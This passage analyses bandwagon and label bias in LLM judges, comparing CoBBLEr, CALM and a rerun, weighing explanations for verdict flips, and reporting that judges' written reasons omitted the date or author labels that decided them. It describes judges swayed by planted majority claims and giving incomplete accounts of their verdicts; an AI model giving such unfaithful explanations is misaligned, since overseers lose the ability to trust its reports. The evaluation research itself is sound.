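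Results with fake citations show why it matters to test an insertion in both responses. When Lukassen and colleagues added a fake citation to the worse response, the median TDM's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. When they added it to the better response, accuracy fell to 41%. The TDMs were marking down whichever response had the citation, but a tester who had added citations only to the worse responses might have concluded that they made the judges more careful. A judge that votes against every majority claim also becomes more accurate when the claims always back the worse response.

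CoBBLEr's claim favors each response in turn, but a judge can produce a valid answer by copying the end of it. The judge has to answer in the form "System _ is better", and the claim ends with "System Star is better". CoBBLEr's irrelevant sentences, such as one about a system's 60-second handstand, contain the name but not the rest of the phrase. ChatGPT's much higher score with the majority claim could therefore come partly from copying. A control such as "It is not known whether System Star is better" would contain the phrase without reporting anyone's opinion.

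### Four readings of a flip

Suppose the controls show that the claim itself changed the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues caution that their flips describe how a judge's output changes with its input, "not why". At least four explanations are possible:

- Deference to the crowd: the judge treats the majority's opinion as a reason to think that the backed response is better.
- Obedience to a hint: the judge takes the claim as a sign of the answer the user wants.
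- Repetition: the judge repeats the label that the prompt named last.
- Tie-breaking: the judge has no clear preference, and the claim is enough to settle the matter.

The second explanation is plausible because, in the rerun of CALM, each LLM judge received the instructions, the responses and the claim together in one user message. Nothing in that message separates the crowd's opinion from the wishes of the person who wrote the instructions.

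The explanations make different predictions for three changes to the test.

| Explanation | The claim says 0% prefer the named response | The claim says 90% instead of 60% | The instructions say to ignore other people's opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | The judge moves to the other response | More flips, unless 60% was already convincing | Fewer flips |
| Obedience to a hint | The judge moves to the other response | Little difference | Few flips, or votes against the majority |
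| Repetition | The judge still picks the named response | No difference | No difference |
| Tie-breaking | The judge moves to the other response, but only in close pairs | Little difference, if any majority can settle a tie | Fewer flips, with something else, such as order, settling the ties |

In CoBBLEr's 0% variant, Vicuna kept picking the named system, which is consistent with repetition. ChatGPT's and Cohere's scores fell to 0, which is evidence against simple repetition in those two models but doesn't distinguish between the other explanations.

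Repetition seems least likely for the judges in the rerun. The 2026 LLM judges typically wrote explanations of 90 to 540 tokens between reading the claim and giving a verdict. In the TDMs' requests, a list of options naming both assistants follows the claim, so a TDM that repeated the last label in the request would always choose B.

On one dataset, an instruction to ignore popular opinion made DeepSeek-V3 more accurate with a misleading claim than it had been with no claim, so its flips weren't mere repetition. Obedience would explain this well, since a warning about the majority may itself suggest that the majority is wrong, but a deferential judge could also have overreacted to the warning. A warning that has no effect doesn't prove repetition either, because judges can fail to follow warnings, as the TDMs' position bias showed.

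Deference and obedience are the hardest to separate because a judge would behave almost the same way under either. A test could separate them by making the crowd's opinion worthless as evidence, for example by claiming that 90% of people *who had not read the responses* believe B is better. A judge that defers to informed opinion should ignore this claim, while a judge looking for a hint might still choose B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 trusts experts more than it trusts earlier LLM judges, which suggests that it weighs the source. However, a user who cites an expert may also seem to be hinting more strongly.

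Good evidence supports tie-breaking as part of the explanation. In the rerun, close calls flipped far more often than confident verdicts. In the tests that used CALM's preference pairs, the TDMs flipped most often on pairs that matched GPT-4 against GPT-4-Turbo, whose responses are probably similar in quality. They flipped least often on pairs that matched tested code against code written by open models. In the bandwagon test, the TDMs and the 2026 LLM judges tended to flip on largely the same prompts (an estimated correlation of 0.96). A flip rate therefore depends partly on the pairs the tester chose, and the same judge could score much better on easier ones.

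The inserted claim changed many probabilities without changing the verdict, so its influence wasn't limited to ties. Tie-breaking is a better explanation of which verdicts flip than of why they move towards the majority, and it can occur alongside any of the other three explanations.

### Why the findings on percentages differ

In CoBBLEr, some judges stopped following the claim when the claimed percentage fell to 0. In CALM, a claimed majority of 90% had no more effect than one of 60%, but in the rerun, the larger majority caused more flips in every TDM and in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

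The CoBBLEr and CALM results are compatible because the two papers varied different things. CoBBLEr's change from 85% to 0% reverses which response the majority supports, while CALM's change from 60% to 90% only makes the majority larger. A judge influenced by which response has the majority, but not by the size of that majority, would react to the change in CoBBLEr and not to the one in CALM.

The disagreement between CALM and its rerun is harder to explain. Sample size accounts for part of it. With about 150 pairs, the difference between two of CALM's robustness rates has a standard error of roughly 5 points, if the errors are independent. CALM could easily have missed a fall as small as the median 2026 LLM judge's, from 0.93 to 0.89, but it is less likely to have missed one as large as GPT-3.5 Turbo's 11 points. The version of the model may also have changed, and CALM's fixed order of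 responses may have affected the result.

Even the TDMs didn't treat the percentage as a probability. If an undecided judge took "60% of people believe B is better" to mean that B has a 60% chance of being better, its probability for B would rise by 0.10. A claim of 90% would raise it by 0.40. The median TDM's increases were 0.06 and 0.13, so the 90% claim had about twice the effect of the 60% claim. If the TDMs had treated the percentages as probabilities, the 90% claim would have had at least 2.7 times the effect, however sure they were beforehand.

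Extending the TDMs' trend down to 50%, where there is no majority, still leaves an increase of about 0.04. This is a rough extrapolation from four points, but it suggests that part of the effect comes from the statement that a response "is better" rather than from the number of people who supposedly agree. Testing a 50% claim would settle the question with little extra work.

A judge that reacts equally to claims of 60% and 90% support may still be treating them as evidence, because the claims never give the size of the crowd. Suppose each person is right 55% of the time and decides independently. In a group of 10, a 6–4 majority multiplies the odds for the backed response by about 1.5, and a 9–1 majority by about 5. In a group of 100, a 60–40 majority multiplies them by about 55, enough to change the verdict of a judge that was 90% sure of the other response. A judge that assumed a large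 crowd would therefore have little reason to react more strongly to 90%. Real people's opinions aren't independent, so the true effect would be smaller, but reacting equally to both percentages is weak evidence that a judge isn't deferring to the crowd.

The results are consistent with each other if judges respond to different parts of the sentence. Vicuna seems to have responded to the name or the wording, while ChatGPT and Cohere probably also responded to which side had the majority. In the rerun, the TDMs and GPT-3.5 Turbo responded somewhat to the size of the margin. GPT-6.1 Sol hardly responded to any of these and kept about 97% of its verdicts at every percentage.

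### How realistic the claim is

In ordinary use, a judge's input rarely states that 90% of people prefer Assistant B. Popularity is more likely to appear as a star rating, an upvote count or a remark inside one of the responses. Lukassen and colleagues raise the same problem with their identity notes, which announce an assistant's identity in a way that is far from how it appears in real text, for instance through names or dialect. Their finding that these notes have little effect therefore doesn't show that the judges treat people fairly. Similarly, a judge whose verdicts don't change when it is given a blunt majority claim may still be influenced by upvotes.

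A blunt claim is easy to recognise and reject, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in the Paris example, so the test may underestimate the effect of subtler cues. But it may also overestimate their effect, because the claim is unusually direct and names the winner in almost the same words as the verdict.

Some evidence suggests that the results carry over to other inserted opinions. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study of Jev outside pairwise judging, in which adding an observer's opinion to the input changed 12.1% of decisions, while adding two unrelated sentences changed 4.6%. But the same claim can have a different effect in a different layout, as it did for Clef when the claim moved to a separate field. A developer who wants to know how a judge will behave in an application should test it with that application's own prompt.

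A flip rate also doesn't measure how often majority claims change a judge's everyday verdicts. If a claim changes 20% of verdicts when it is present but appears in 1% of prompts, it changes 2 verdicts in 1,000. Koo and colleagues compare their inserted sentences to adversarial attacks, and this is probably the best way to read a bandwagon score. It measures how often a judge's verdict changes when someone plants a claim or a developer leaves one in a template.

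A more realistic test could show judges real vote counts, since half of CoBBLEr's questions come from a Reddit forum where users vote on the answers. But real votes carry some information about quality, so a judge that followed them might be right. More realistic claims therefore make it harder to call a flip a mistake without first measuring how reliable such claims are.

### Whether explanations mention the influence

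In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) give reason to doubt that a developer can detect the effect of a claim by reading the judge's explanations. They added labels stating who had written each response (a human, an expert, an LLM or an unknown source) or when (1950 or 2025), and then swapped the labels. They didn't test majority claims.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 100 pairs of answers from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. The table shows how often they chose the first response, depending on which date it had.

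| Judge | Data | First response dated 2025, second 1950 | First response dated 1950, second 2025 | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ELI5 | 72% | 42% | 30 |
| GPT-4o | LitBench | 77% | 61% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ELI5 | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LitBench | 77% | 73% | 4 |

Labels about the author had effects of up to 22 points, though many differences were under 8 points and could be due to chance with only 100 pairs. According to Marioriyad and colleagues, the judges' explanations never mentioned a label as a reason for the verdict, citing clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

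The lack of any mention of the label in the explanations is informative only where the label changed the verdict. For GPT-4o on ELI5, swapping the dates must have changed the verdict in at least 30 of the 100 pairs. In each of those pairs, one of the two verdicts must differ from the one GPT-4o would have given without dates, assuming it would have answered consistently. So at least 30 of its 200 explanations left out the dates even though they determined the verdict.

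The format may have encouraged this. The judges had to name the selected response before giving a brief reason, so the reason could not affect the choice. They were also instructed to consider correctness and clarity, the kinds of reasons they gave. In CALM, a judge explains its verdict before giving it and has more room to discuss the claim.

Explanations sometimes mention majority claims. GPT-4-Turbo cited "general consensus" when it changed its verdict on the taste of bread, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 brought up the 90% figure to reject it. But neither a mention nor a stated rejection proves whether the claim affected the verdict. To find out how accurately the explanations report the claim's influence, a tester would have to count mentions separately for verdicts that changed and verdicts that didn't. For a single verdict, the only practical check is to remove the claim and ask again, preferably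 several times.
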